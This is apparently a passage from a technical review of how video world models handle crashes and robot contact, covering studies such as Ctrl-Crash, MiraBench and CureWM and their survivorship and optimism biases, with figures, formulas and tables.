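Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) built *Ctrl-Crash*, a video generator for crashes. They trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator, on about 7,500 dashcam crash clips, then added controls. The model takes the first frame, a box around each road user in each later frame, and a label for the type of crash or for no crash. Changing only the label can give the same scene a different ending.

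Forty students from the lab ranked Ctrl-Crash above two earlier crash generators for both physical realism and picture quality, but those were weak baselines whose videos were shaky or choppy. More general generators also fail badly on crashes. Ctrl-V, a driving model, was given boxes describing a head-on collision and generated two blurred cars, one of which vanished at the moment of impact.

Chen and colleagues leave Ctrl-Crash and similar models out of their benchmark. They argue that a model given a full set of bounding boxes already has the path of every car before, during and after the impact, and only fills in the appearance. Its momentum residual would therefore measure how well the person or program that drew the boxes followed the laws of mechanics. The objection is sound when the model is given all the boxes. It also means that a developer who supplies them can't take a realistic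 crash as evidence that the model has learned mechanics.

Ctrl-Crash can also run with boxes for only the first few frames, or with none, leaving the model to generate the rest of the cars' motion. Its Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) was 324 with boxes in all 25 frames, 376 with boxes in three, and 422 without boxes. In these runs the model still receives a label specifying that a crash will happen and which vehicles it involves, so the results don't show whether it would predict a crash without that label.

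Gosselin and colleagues did not measure momentum or energy. Their clips run at six frames per second, so an impact lasting a tenth of a second can fall entirely between two frames. They also note that flat boxes convey rotation poorly, which makes spinning cars less realistic.

### When the ego vehicle hits something

CrashTwin simulates crashes between two cars, seen from a third. Chen and colleagues avoid crashes involving the camera car because the video loses the speed information the researchers need. But in tests of driving software, collisions involving the ego vehicle usually matter most.

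In the closed loop, if the program that calculates the car's next position has no record of a lorry ahead, it sends the world model a path through the lorry. The model must then either follow the path and break the laws of mechanics or depart from the path.

In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict in six video models that let a user steer a walking camera through a scene. They steered the camera into obstacles on 100 routes through game-engine scenes, where the true position of every wall is known. They counted a violation if the camera entered a solid object, jumped across it between frames, or made it disappear on approach. The violation rate averaged 74% across the models and was 89% for LingBot-World 2.0. Dai and colleagues suspect that the training videos rarely, if ever, show a wall blocking a commanded movement.

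The models had the information they needed to avoid this. Dai and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity, without changing the model, whether the next movement would hit something. Using activity from the first noise-removal step of the new frames, the network missed between 0.6% and 11.5% of the unsafe movements, depending on the model, and its false alarms ranged from 4% to 49%. V-JEPA 2's internal activity also contained information about the hidden ball that its output did not reflect.

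Dai and colleagues use the warning to replace an unsafe movement with a stop or a slide along the wall, which cuts the average violation rate to 16%. This suits a game but would be dangerous in a driving test, because a policy about to hit a wall would appear to stop in front of it and the results would omit the crash. A tester could instead record the warning as a collision, if false alarms were rare enough.

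### Grippers that move things without touching them

In robot manipulation, most impacts are gentle, and the harder problem is predicting whether the gripper touches an object and whether the object responds. This is difficult to learn from video because a gripper in front of a cup can look almost the same from one camera as one touching it.

In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had two people check 761 robot videos from five generators for several errors. Before discussing their disagreements, the two agreed on 86% to 95% of the videos, depending on the error. For each of four errors, the table shows the share of each generator's videos in which they found it.

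| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object passes into or through a solid | Rigid object changes shape | Robot's rigid parts bend or stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 20% | 11% | 24% | 74% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 37% | 15% | 33% | 75% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43% | 11% | 29% | 92% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 45% | 22% | 47% | 56% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 81% | 53% | 58% | 82% |

The first three models are built for robotics and other physical tasks, and the last two are general video generators. Specialised training seems to improve the objects in the videos more than the robot, whose arm deformed in at least half of each generator's videos. Cosmos3 Nano made videos for 239 tasks and the others for about 130, so small differences between rows mean little. Yang and colleagues also built automatic detectors for these errors, but they flag 8% to 18% of genuine robot recordings, so the human labels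 are safer evidence.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 300 tasks, using an automatic judge trained on human ratings. All 13 models scored lowest in the same two categories. One covers cause and effect in contact, where an object may rise while the gripper closes on empty space, move with the robot before contact, or follow the gripper across a gap after release. The other covers support and motion, with failures such as objects that hover or fall at the wrong speed.

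The best three models, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3, passed the test for overlapping solid objects in 98% to 99% of videos. They passed in only 83% to 86% of videos in the two weak categories, where objects move for no physical reason. Twelve of the 13 models did worse with grippers than with robot hands, and most did worst from the wrist camera, a view that the Gemini Robotics world model also has to generate.

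Failure rates depend heavily on the tasks and the judge. Wan2.2 5B failed the contact test in 44% of WorldPhy's videos but in 81% of RoboProbe's. HunyuanVideo 1.5 did better than Cosmos 3 in one study and worse in the other, although the two studies may have used different versions of Cosmos.

Both studies prompted the models with text and an image. A world model used for testing also receives the robot's actions, but these do not solve the problem. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) explains that an action specifies where the robot goes, and the model must predict how everything else responds. In the paper's examples, a released cup rises with the open gripper, and a slice of bread separates from the spatula dragging it. The paper proposes using a simulator to predict how points in the scene move and the video model to render the result.

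### Do the models learn laws or copy examples?

We can't settle this question with real video because nobody knows exactly which crashes a commercial model was trained on. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* by making their own videos in a two-dimensional simulator. According to the study's project page, the simulator shows plain geometric shapes whose motion follows classical laws such as inertia and conservation of energy. The researchers could produce as much training video as they wanted and choose exactly what to leave out.

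The models predicted motion perfectly in situations like those in training, improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, and failed in situations outside the training range. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of extracting a general rule. Colour matters most in determining which example is closest, followed by size, velocity and then shape. If a driving model did the same, it might show a fast crash between two red hatchbacks as a slow one because its training data included a slow crash between similar-looking cars.

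Later work is more encouraging. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that large video generators make objects fall too slowly and break Galileo's principle that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The scale of a generated scene is unknown, so fall times alone can't establish the strength of gravity. The ratio of two fall times can still test the law, because fall time grows with the square root of height, so doubling the height should lengthen the fall by a factor of 1.41 at any scale. The study found that further training on only 100 examples corrected the errors, including in scenes the model had not seen.

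*Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a generator on simulated collisions. When its developers replaced the struck object with one of a different mass, the moving object ended up in a different place. They take this as evidence that the model has learned how mass affects collisions, but checking the direction of a change is a much weaker test than measuring how much momentum passes between the two bodies. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that generators trained only to predict pictures reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

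Collisions remain difficult in the newer tests. *Principia* (2026) describes one video from its momentum test as implausible because both blocks travel the same distance after the impact. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally do worse when several laws act in turn, because the position and speed that result from one must become the starting point for the next. A road crash has this structure, with braking, then impact, then a slide.

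The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators learn patterns that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. A generator may therefore handle crashes well within the range of its training and still be unreliable beyond it. CrashTwin's simulated crashes stop at 50 km/h. A car at 100 km/h has four times the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and even the crash-trained model has not been evaluated at the higher speed.

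## Why do driving models imagine safe endings to dangerous situations?

Many driving models do not generate a crash even when the real situation ended in a collision within a second, so there is no generated crash whose mechanics can be checked. The main cause is that developers train these models mostly on fleet data, which consists of recordings from vehicles in ordinary driving, nearly all of which end safely.

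In November 2026, the Wisconsin researchers published *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, which calls the result survivorship bias. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that contains only the cases that survived a danger. Three widely used driving datasets, nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM, consist almost entirely of driving without collisions.

### Why a model learns to predict a rescue

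Fleet data contain few crashes. More importantly, the dangerous situations they do contain usually end safely, because drivers resolve most conflicts before they become serious. A recording may show a lorry braking hard ahead, for example, but the driver nearly always slows down in time.

A diffusion model that fits its training data well generates each ending about as often as that ending follows similar situations in the data. This can differ greatly from how often it happens on the road:

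crash odds in the data = k × crash odds on the road

A driving model can imagine safe endings to dangerous situations because crashes are less likely than safe endings to get into its training data. Suppose that a certain situation ends in a crash 90 times out of 100, or 9 crashes for each safe ending. If a crash is a thousand times less likely than a safe ending to get into the dataset, the data contains only 0.009 crashes for each safe ending. A model that learns this data correctly will generate a crash in about 1% of runs, although the real rate is 90%.

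The model also receives the path that the ego vehicle is about to take, but this doesn't guarantee that it will generate a collision when the path runs through a stationary van. Human drivers brake or steer before they reach the van, so fleet data contain almost no examples of such a path, and the training loss hardly constrains what the model generates for one. Following the path with the van still in place would cause a collision, but a model that has no examples of impacts is likely to change the car's motion or the van instead. Robot datasets built from successful demonstrations create a similar bias.

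### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers tested this on 100 real accidents from MM-AU, a public collection of dashcam accident videos. All 100 involved the car carrying the camera. For each accident, they started a world model at four moments, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each time, the model received one image and the car's recorded path, but no information about where the other road users would go. It generated 25 frames, and a person who did not know which model had made the video judged whether it showed a collision.

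Two vehicles that approach each other at a combined 10 metres per second are 5 metres apart half a second before they touch. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, twice the hard braking in the earlier pedestrian example. The crash is usually unavoidable by then, so uncertainty about the future can't by itself explain why a model fails to predict it.

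The researchers tested two open driving models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), on 100 scenes. When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes (95% confidence interval about 5% to 16%) and GEM in 12% (about 7% to 20%). Both models did even worse when started earlier.

The researchers sorted the videos without a collision into four groups:

- **The ego vehicle leaves its path**, for example by slowing down or stopping before the conflict. This was the most common outcome for both models.
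- **The gap stops closing**, because the other vehicle moves in step with the ego vehicle, or because the scene freezes or degrades.
- **The other road user changes speed or direction** and so avoids the collision.
- **The other road user vanishes.**

The first two groups make up nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In one accident, a van crosses in front of the ego vehicle and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM stopped the ego vehicle, although the path GEM was given did not stop there. In another, the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. Vista made that car keep pace with the ego vehicle, and GEM made it speed away.

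These errors need different checks. If the ego vehicle leaves its path in the video, the simulator's calculated position puts the car inside the van while the video shows it waiting behind. A tester can find this error by estimating the car's motion from the video and comparing it with the path. If the van vanishes or pulls away, the same check won't reveal the error because the car still follows its path.

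Each run starts from different random noise, so generating many videos of a scene might produce the missing crashes. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) tried a more efficient method, adjusting the starting noise step by step so that a model that interprets video became more confident that a collision occurred, while keeping the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Even with this steering, the original Vista could not generate collisions. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than unsteered videos from a version of Vista that the team had trained further on data including real collisions.

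The two studies differ slightly, since the Wisconsin test did find collisions in 9% of Vista's videos. But both suggest that the model has learned little about crashes, so running it more times would produce few of them.

### Adding real crashes to the training data

The Wisconsin researchers' remedy is what they call a neutral world model. They started from Stable Video Diffusion, the generator that Ctrl-Crash also uses, and trained it on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show crashes and the rest show uneventful driving from earlier in the videos. The researchers repeated clips with turns five times because most driving is straight. Crashes make up 41% of the samples in the final mixture.

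They also changed the loss. Small objects count for little in an ordinary squared error, so they gave extra weight to the parts of each frame that contain other road users:

L = Σ (1 + q·A)(ẑ − z)²

Here *z* is the compressed real video and *ẑ* is the model's reconstruction. *A* is large inside road users' boxes and close to zero elsewhere, and *q* is 1 if the model receives boxes for that frame and 0 otherwise. The full loss also includes a weight for the amount of noise. The background keeps a weight of one, so the model still has to learn the road and the sky.

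| Share of videos in which the model generated a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accidents, from 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 ordinary clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The first row shows collision recall, and the other two show false collision rates. The improvement in recall is far too large to be due to chance, since the new model's confidence interval runs from about 78% to 91%. The new model's images of routine driving were at least as good as the older models' by the usual measures.

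The clips in the second row have the same dashcam look as the accident videos, but that look alone usually does not make the model generate a crash. The difference between 8% and 2% is four clips against one, so chance could explain it. If the true rate is near 8%, though, a test of ordinary driving would contain many more invented crashes than real ones.

We can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the accident videos and how much from the new loss, because the researchers compared models with and without the loss only when they used boxes to specify where other road users should go. For each of 158 nuScenes scenes, a separate program planned one path that brought a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the ego vehicle and another that avoided the conflict. Road users followed their boxes more closely with the new loss, and the improvement was largest for pedestrians.

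In that experiment, vehicles moved sideways by about 96% of the prescribed amount and pedestrians by 84%, so a pedestrian may end up slightly further from the car's path than the tester intended. The accident videos probably help more than the loss does, because Seo and colleagues also got Vista to generate collisions after training it on collision data without this loss.

Neither of the main tests includes near misses, in which a driver only just avoids a crash. A model trained on accident videos is most likely to go wrong on these, because the dangerous situations in its training videos always end in an accident. The factor *k* in the earlier formula is then much greater than 1. Suppose a situation ends in a crash once in 100 times, and a video of a crash is 50 times as likely to get into the dataset as a video of a safe ending, so *k* is 50. The odds of a crash in the data are 50 to 99,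 and the model would generate a crash in about a third of runs. The researchers describe their model as neither optimistic nor pessimistic, but only a test on near misses with known endings could confirm this.

### What the 86% depends on

Giving the new model the ego car's recorded path may have made the crash test easier. The videos run at six frames per second, and the model receives the car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, or 0.8 to 3.3 seconds after the start. When the start is half a second before impact, all four positions come after the collision and may show that the car stopped abruptly or was knocked sideways.

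The new model was trained on thousands of such paths and may have learned to associate them with crashes. A model trained on safe driving may treat the same path as ordinary braking and show the car stopping slightly too early, which is the most common way Vista and GEM avoid the collision. In a test of driving software, the path contains no such clue to a crash, because the program that calculates it has no record of the impact.

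The paths are also estimates, because dashcam videos include no steering or speed data. The researchers reconstructed the car's motion from the images, and the scale of that motion depends on a network's estimate of distance. An error in a path can turn a collision into a miss for any of the models.

The test accidents were not in the training set, but they come from the same collection, with similar cameras and sources. MM-AU combines older datasets with clips from video websites, so the same crash could appear in both the training and test sets under different file names. Seo and colleagues' result, which uses different collision videos, makes it less likely that the gain is specific to MM-AU.

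People judged the outcomes from short, low-resolution videos, and the study does not report how often two people agreed. Disagreement of up to 14%, as seen with RoboProbe's robot videos, could shift the figures by several points but could not explain a gap between 12% and 86%. Each model also generated only one video per start, so the test shows how often it produced a crash across scenes, not how likely a crash is in any one scene.

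The study compares two academic models, neither of them new by late 2026. It doesn't show how often newer company systems, such as X-World 1.6 and GAIA-3, generate safe endings in place of crashes. A developer that has accident recordings from its own fleet may already have trained on them.

### Choosing between two paths

A model that predicts crashes more accurately should also help a car choose a safer path. The Wisconsin researchers tested this by generating a four-second video for each of two possible paths and scoring the videos:

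R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

*C* measures comfort and *P* progress along the road. *T* falls if another road user comes within a metre of the car, and falls further the sooner this happens. *S* is 1, but drops to 0.5 or less if that distance is under half a metre. An object detector finds the road users in the generated frames, and a simple camera model estimates how far away they are. Software selects the path with the higher score.

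If the model fails to predict a hazard, this score is wrong in two ways. The dangerous path keeps its full marks for safety, and braking loses marks for slow progress. The formula gives credit for slowing down only if the model predicts a hazard on the car's current course. In one example with a pedestrian dummy, the neutral model scored driving on at 0.06 and braking at 0.98. With Vista's videos, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, so the software chose to drive towards the dummy.

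One experiment used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path in a short simulation of a real scene, where other road users do not react to the car. The researchers picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Choosing between the two policies' paths with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model's videos gave 0.783. A perfect choice would have scored 0.959, and always following the same policy would have scored between about 0.48 and 0.58. These averages imply that the neutral model led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes, and Vista in 58% to 66%. The result may not extend to scenes where the two paths are closer in quality.

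For the other experiment, the researchers drove a research van towards a dummy that a person pulled across the road on a cart. They ran six trials, some in snow and some with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they took five moments before the crossing, when the van should drive on, and five after it began, when the van should brake. A system that always braked would therefore fail half the test.

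| Correct choices | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30 moments) | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (30 moments) | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model's three mistakes all came at the last moment before the dummy started to cross, and each would have made the van brake early. Vista's mistakes would have kept the van driving towards the dummy. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stays at the same distance while the van is supposedly driving forwards.

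These experiments partly resolve the doubt about the recorded ego path, because neither used a path that ran through a crash. The neutral model favoured braking over continuing only when the dummy was about to cross or already crossing, so it does not predict danger every time a pedestrian is near. But the van was moving at only 2 to 4 metres per second, and the 60 moments come from six trials. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car at 50 km/h is a much harder case.

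The model uses one front camera, so it can't predict a collision with a vehicle approaching from outside the camera's view. It also takes 23 seconds to generate each four-second video, which is too slow to run in a moving car. The study didn't examine drift, which a longer closed-loop test would add.

### Dangerous driving from a simulator

Examples of bad outcomes can come from simulators as well as real accident videos. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) took its examples from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. The model was trained on 4 million clips of web driving videos, 85,000 clips of expert driving from NAVSIM and 88,000 clips from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips were hazardous. In each hazardous clip, a competent program drove for one second, then another took over for four. The second program might turn sharply, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate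 into the vehicle ahead.

Compared with training on accident videos, the strength of this approach is that the simulator records exactly what the car did, so the model can learn what follows from a bad action. During training, Yang and colleagues sometimes hid the ego path for ordinary clips but never for CARLA clips. The earlier frames don't show why a car suddenly swerves off the road, so without the path the model might have learned that such swerves happen at random.

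ReSim's clearest gain is in following the commanded path. Failure to do so causes the most common failure of Vista and GEM. The ReSim paper's test of normal driving used 540 real scenes from a Waymo dataset that ReSim had not trained on. The average distance between the commanded path and the path estimated from the generated video was 1.89 for Vista and 0.86 for ReSim. Without the CARLA clips in its training, ReSim's error was 1.18. Real videos gave 0.58 because the estimate is imperfect. For dangerous paths, 15 people compared videos from the three models, and ReSim won most votes both for realism and for following the path.

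ReSim can also choose between paths planned by two policies. In 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded, the paths ReSim chose scored an average of 74.1 out of 100. Always choosing the better path would have scored 94.2. Without the CARLA clips, ReSim scored 69.7. Vista scored 59.2, which is worse than averaging the two planned paths (66.8). But Vista uses its own reward method, while ReSim uses a separate network that learned from CARLA to penalise collisions and other faults, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. The ReSim and Wisconsin figures are not comparable because the two teams used different scenes and policies.

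Yang and colleagues did not measure collision recall on real accidents, so ReSim could follow a dangerous path accurately and still make the other car vanish at the end. They show failures in which the ego vehicle passes through a parapet and hidden objects change when they reappear. CARLA's crashes also have the look and simplified physics of a game engine, and almost all the danger in the hazardous clips comes from the ego vehicle's own mistakes. Accident videos also include other drivers' mistakes, such as a van crossing at the wrong moment, and a developer could train on both these videos and CARLA clips.

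### What accident videos contain and leave out

*Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-AU, a dataset of 11,727 dashcam videos with about 2.2 million frames, taken from four older datasets and from sites such as YouTube, Bilibili and Tencent. Volunteers marked the start and end of each accident and the moment of collision, and each video has one of 58 accident types. The next largest real dataset that the team lists, DoTA, has 5,586 clips.

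About 86% of the videos in MM-AU show sunny weather, and only 57 videos show fog. City streets appear in 64% of the videos, motorways in 9%, and tunnels in 50 videos. A model trained on MM-AU therefore has far fewer examples of crashes at motorway speed than of crashes in town. Many of the videos also stop as soon as the accident ends, so there is little footage of what follows, such as a second collision.

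The labels contain errors too. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an accident labelled as ending at frame 140, although the motorcycle does not come to rest until frame 186. The label also gives speed as the cause, when the more direct cause seems to be that the motorcycle was travelling the wrong way. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) corrected the frame rates and labels for accidents involving the camera car before using them. Such errors matter for the Wisconsin test because a start "0.5 seconds before impact" is only as accurate as the label for the impact.

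Developers remove more material when they prepare the videos. For Ctrl-Crash, Gosselin and colleagues discarded blurred or blocky footage and clips with cuts between shots. They also excluded scenes with visible people to avoid generating violent content. The Wisconsin researchers used this prepared version but don't report whether they kept the exclusion of people. If they did, the neutral model was trained on few or no examples of a car hitting a pedestrian, and the slow trials with a dummy are the main evidence that it can predict such a collision.

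## Do robot world models show failed actions succeeding?

In one robot test, the written instruction describes a humanoid that grasps a milk carton, tries to lift it and fails. Given this instruction and an image of the scene, the video generator Wan2.2 produced a video in which the robot lifts the carton cleanly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *MiraBench* that the carton looks right in all 16 frames they checked. The video breaks no law of mechanics, but it is wrong because the instruction called for a failed lift.

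Yang and colleagues call this tendency optimism bias. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which can bias a model much as safe fleet data bias a driving model. They suggest that a model's prediction combines two influences:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The prior covers what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual covers how the action changes it. Suppose the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and the action multiplies the odds of failure by 20. Success is still about 5 times as likely as failure, so the model shows a failure in only about one video out of six. The formula is a hypothesis about what the models learn, and the benchmark measures only the result.

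### What MiraBench measures

MiraBench scores a model at three levels. Physics adherence covers whether the object keeps its shape, size, colour and material, remains the same object after something hides it, and falls or slides with steady acceleration. Action-following covers whether the video shows the robot completing an ordinary task with the objects intact. The optimism test covers actions that should fail.

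The team produced such actions by altering successful ones in six ways. The hand grips too weakly, lets go mid-carry, or opens before the arm arrives. The arms shake during contact, the wrists tilt, or the arm overshoots the object. For models that take joint commands, the team edited the command values, for example by halving those for the hand after the first 40% of the task. For models that take text, it described the fault in words, such as a grasp with "only 0.1 newton of grip force".

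An AI judge then compared seven late frames from the altered run with the corresponding frames from the normal run. If most pairs showed the object in the same place or state, the video counted as optimistic. Failure preservation is the share of altered runs that were not optimistic. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot.

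| Model | Input | Object consistency | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 51.7 | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 65.2 | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 96 | 56.4 |
| DreamDojo 2B | Joint commands | 21.3 | 14 | 48.7 |
| WanX | Text | 77.2 | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100 | 35.9 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10.3 | 76 | 30.8 |
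| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 43.3 | 92 | 23.1 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 30.5 | 68 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 30.3 | 54 | 15.4 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Joint commands | 38.7 | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 53.0 | 92 | 12.8 |

Kling completed every ordinary task but kept only about a third of the failed actions as failures. Training on GR-1 recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo's task completion from 14 to 92 but lowered its failure preservation from 49 to 23. Before this training, the larger DreamDojo preserved far fewer failures than the smaller one. The scores rest on few videos, since nearly all the failure figures match a count out of 39. On that count, the smaller DreamDojo-GR1 model would have preserved nine failures and the larger one five, a difference that could be due to chance.

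The ranking is doubtful for other reasons. The judge counts any clear difference between the two runs as a preserved failure, so a model whose videos vary erratically can score well. This may explain part of Wan 2.1's lead, because human raters in a pilot study found only 7% of its videos physically plausible. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of 294 videos but caught only a third of Happy Horse's optimistic ones. The human-rated optimism rates also differ between two of the paper's tables, from 35.7% to 62.1% for Happy Horse and from 50.0% to 3.4% for Wan 2.1.

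### Altered actions often still succeed

Yang and colleagues assume that their altered actions always fail, but did not run them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of alteration, at several strengths, on successful demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, one of four task suites in the LIBERO robot simulator. Of 1,680 altered runs, 1,196 still succeeded. At full strength, opening the hand early during the carry caused only 5 failures in 56 runs, while an insufficient grip caused 40.

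The two studies use different robots and strengths, so these rates do not apply to MiraBench. They still suggest that some videos MiraBench counts as optimistic show what would really have happened.

Xu and colleagues use the real outcomes to retrain world models, in a method they call CureWM:

1. They take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as the grasp or the carry.
2. They alter the actions from that moment on, at several strengths, and leave the earlier actions unchanged.
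3. They run each altered sequence in simulation or on a real robot, and record the video and whether the task succeeded.
4. They train the released model further on its original data plus both the failed and the successful altered runs, without changing its design or its loss.

The pairing of outcomes matters because a model can otherwise ignore the action. If every scene in the data comes with only one action, the scene alone is enough to predict every outcome. Now suppose that the data contain the same scene twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, *p*. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its total penalty is

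−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at *p* = ½, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action and predicts success with 88% probability in one case and 12% in the other pays only 0.26. The proof applies to a simplified training objective, so it shows why such pairs should help but does not guarantee that a large model will learn from them.

The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that generates actions, future images and a value that scores how well the task is going. Xu and colleagues measured optimism as the share of failing actions that receive a value above 0.5. The official training data held 2,000 recordings, including 300 failures. CureWM added 242 failed and 580 successful altered runs.

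On 484 other failures from LIBERO-Goal, further training on the official data alone left optimism at 80%. CureWM lowered it to an average of 38% across four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43%. The paper's main result is the 30% run, the best of the four.

All 484 test failures are new, but only 53 come from demonstrations that were absent from the official data. On those 53, optimism fell from 28% to 11%, but they derive from just three demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

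### Why lower optimism is no proof of repair

A model can become less optimistic without getting better at telling good actions from bad ones, by predicting failure more often for every action. Suppose it gives two successful actions the values 0.9 and 0.7 and two failing actions 0.8 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts that both failing actions will succeed, so its optimism is 100%. Subtracting 0.45 from every value lowers its optimism to zero, but the model then also predicts that both successful actions will fail.

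A standard measure of that ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (1 / n₊n₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 if Vᵢ⁺ > Vⱼ⁻; ½ if equal; 0 otherwise]

Here *V⁺* and *V⁻* are the values of the successful and failing actions, and *n₊* and *n₋* are the counts of each. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In the example, the success has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 both before and after the subtraction.

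Xu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for all four LIBERO suites, although CureWM's altered runs came only from LIBERO-Goal. Each cell gives the result after training on official data alone, then the result with CureWM's main model.

| Suite | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes called failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
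| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

LIBERO-10 had the least optimistic model of any suite because the model gave almost every action a low value. It classified 99% of successes as failures, and its AUROC was no better than chance, so its low optimism doesn't make it trustworthy.

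The training targets probably contribute to this. The target for a successful recording shrinks by 1% for every step that remains before the end, so it is below 0.5 when success is more than 69 steps away (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). LIBERO-10 tasks are long, so a good action often comes well before the end. A different threshold could therefore change the optimism figure, but not the AUROC.

On LIBERO-Goal, the gain in AUROC reflects a real but uneven improvement. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early release, but barely changed for shaking arms, overshooting or early opening of the hand. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successes misclassified as failures nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%. The model seems to have partly learned to treat a tilted wrist as a failure, although many tilted grasps succeed.

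Xu and colleagues also trained a model with all the altered runs labelled as failures, as if nobody had checked the outcomes, although 580 had succeeded. On the failures used in training, this model's optimism was 10%, lower than CureWM's 17%, but it also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15. On the test failures, its optimism was 58%, about twice that of the main CureWM model.

### The test on a physical arm

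For the hardware test, Xu and colleagues trained a robot world model called Ctrl-World on recordings of a Franka arm successfully picking up a cup and putting it down. CureWM then added 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs, all carried out by the real arm.

Ctrl-World has no value output, so the team compared the last predicted image with two recorded images, one from the failed run and one from the successful run it was based on:

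s = d(predicted, failed) − d(predicted, successful)

The distance *d* is the average squared difference between compressed images. If *s* is positive, the prediction is closer to the success. In two evaluations with 15 failing actions each, the model trained only on successful demonstrations made predictions that looked like successes for 27 of the 30 actions. With CureWM, this fell to 10. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.96, so the model separated successes from failures better and did not just predict failure more often.

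The distance score overstates how often the models show failed actions succeeding, though. Three people watched videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them. They judged that 8 of the 15 failing actions succeeded in videos from the model before repair, compared with 13 by the distance score. In CureWM's videos they judged that none succeeded, compared with 6 by the score. CureWM did better by both measures, but the true rate before repair was probably closer to half than to nine-tenths.

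CureWM also had more data, with 145 recordings against 31. Adding only the 24 successful altered runs to the smaller set left all 15 predictions in the first evaluation looking like successes, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the failed runs.

### Training without real outcomes

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) judge only whether the generated video is plausible, so they don't need to run every altered action in a simulator or on a robot. They shift the end point of a recorded gripper path, calculate the joint movements that would reach it, and have their world model generate several videos of the result. The real outcome is unknown, but some errors are still visible, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it.

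The team collected human labels for defects in generated videos and trained a second model to detect them. This detector estimates the probability that each new video shows a defect in the robot, in the objects or in their interaction. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the world model to generate videos with fewer predicted defects. On 4,893 held-out clips, the detector matched the human label for interaction defects 83% of the time.

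Three people then checked each model's videos of 160 altered actions without knowing which model had made them. The share with an interaction defect fell from 48% before this training to 6.25% after it. The gripper's path was already accurate and changed little. A rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had defects in 7.5% of its videos, only two videos more than DreamTrue.

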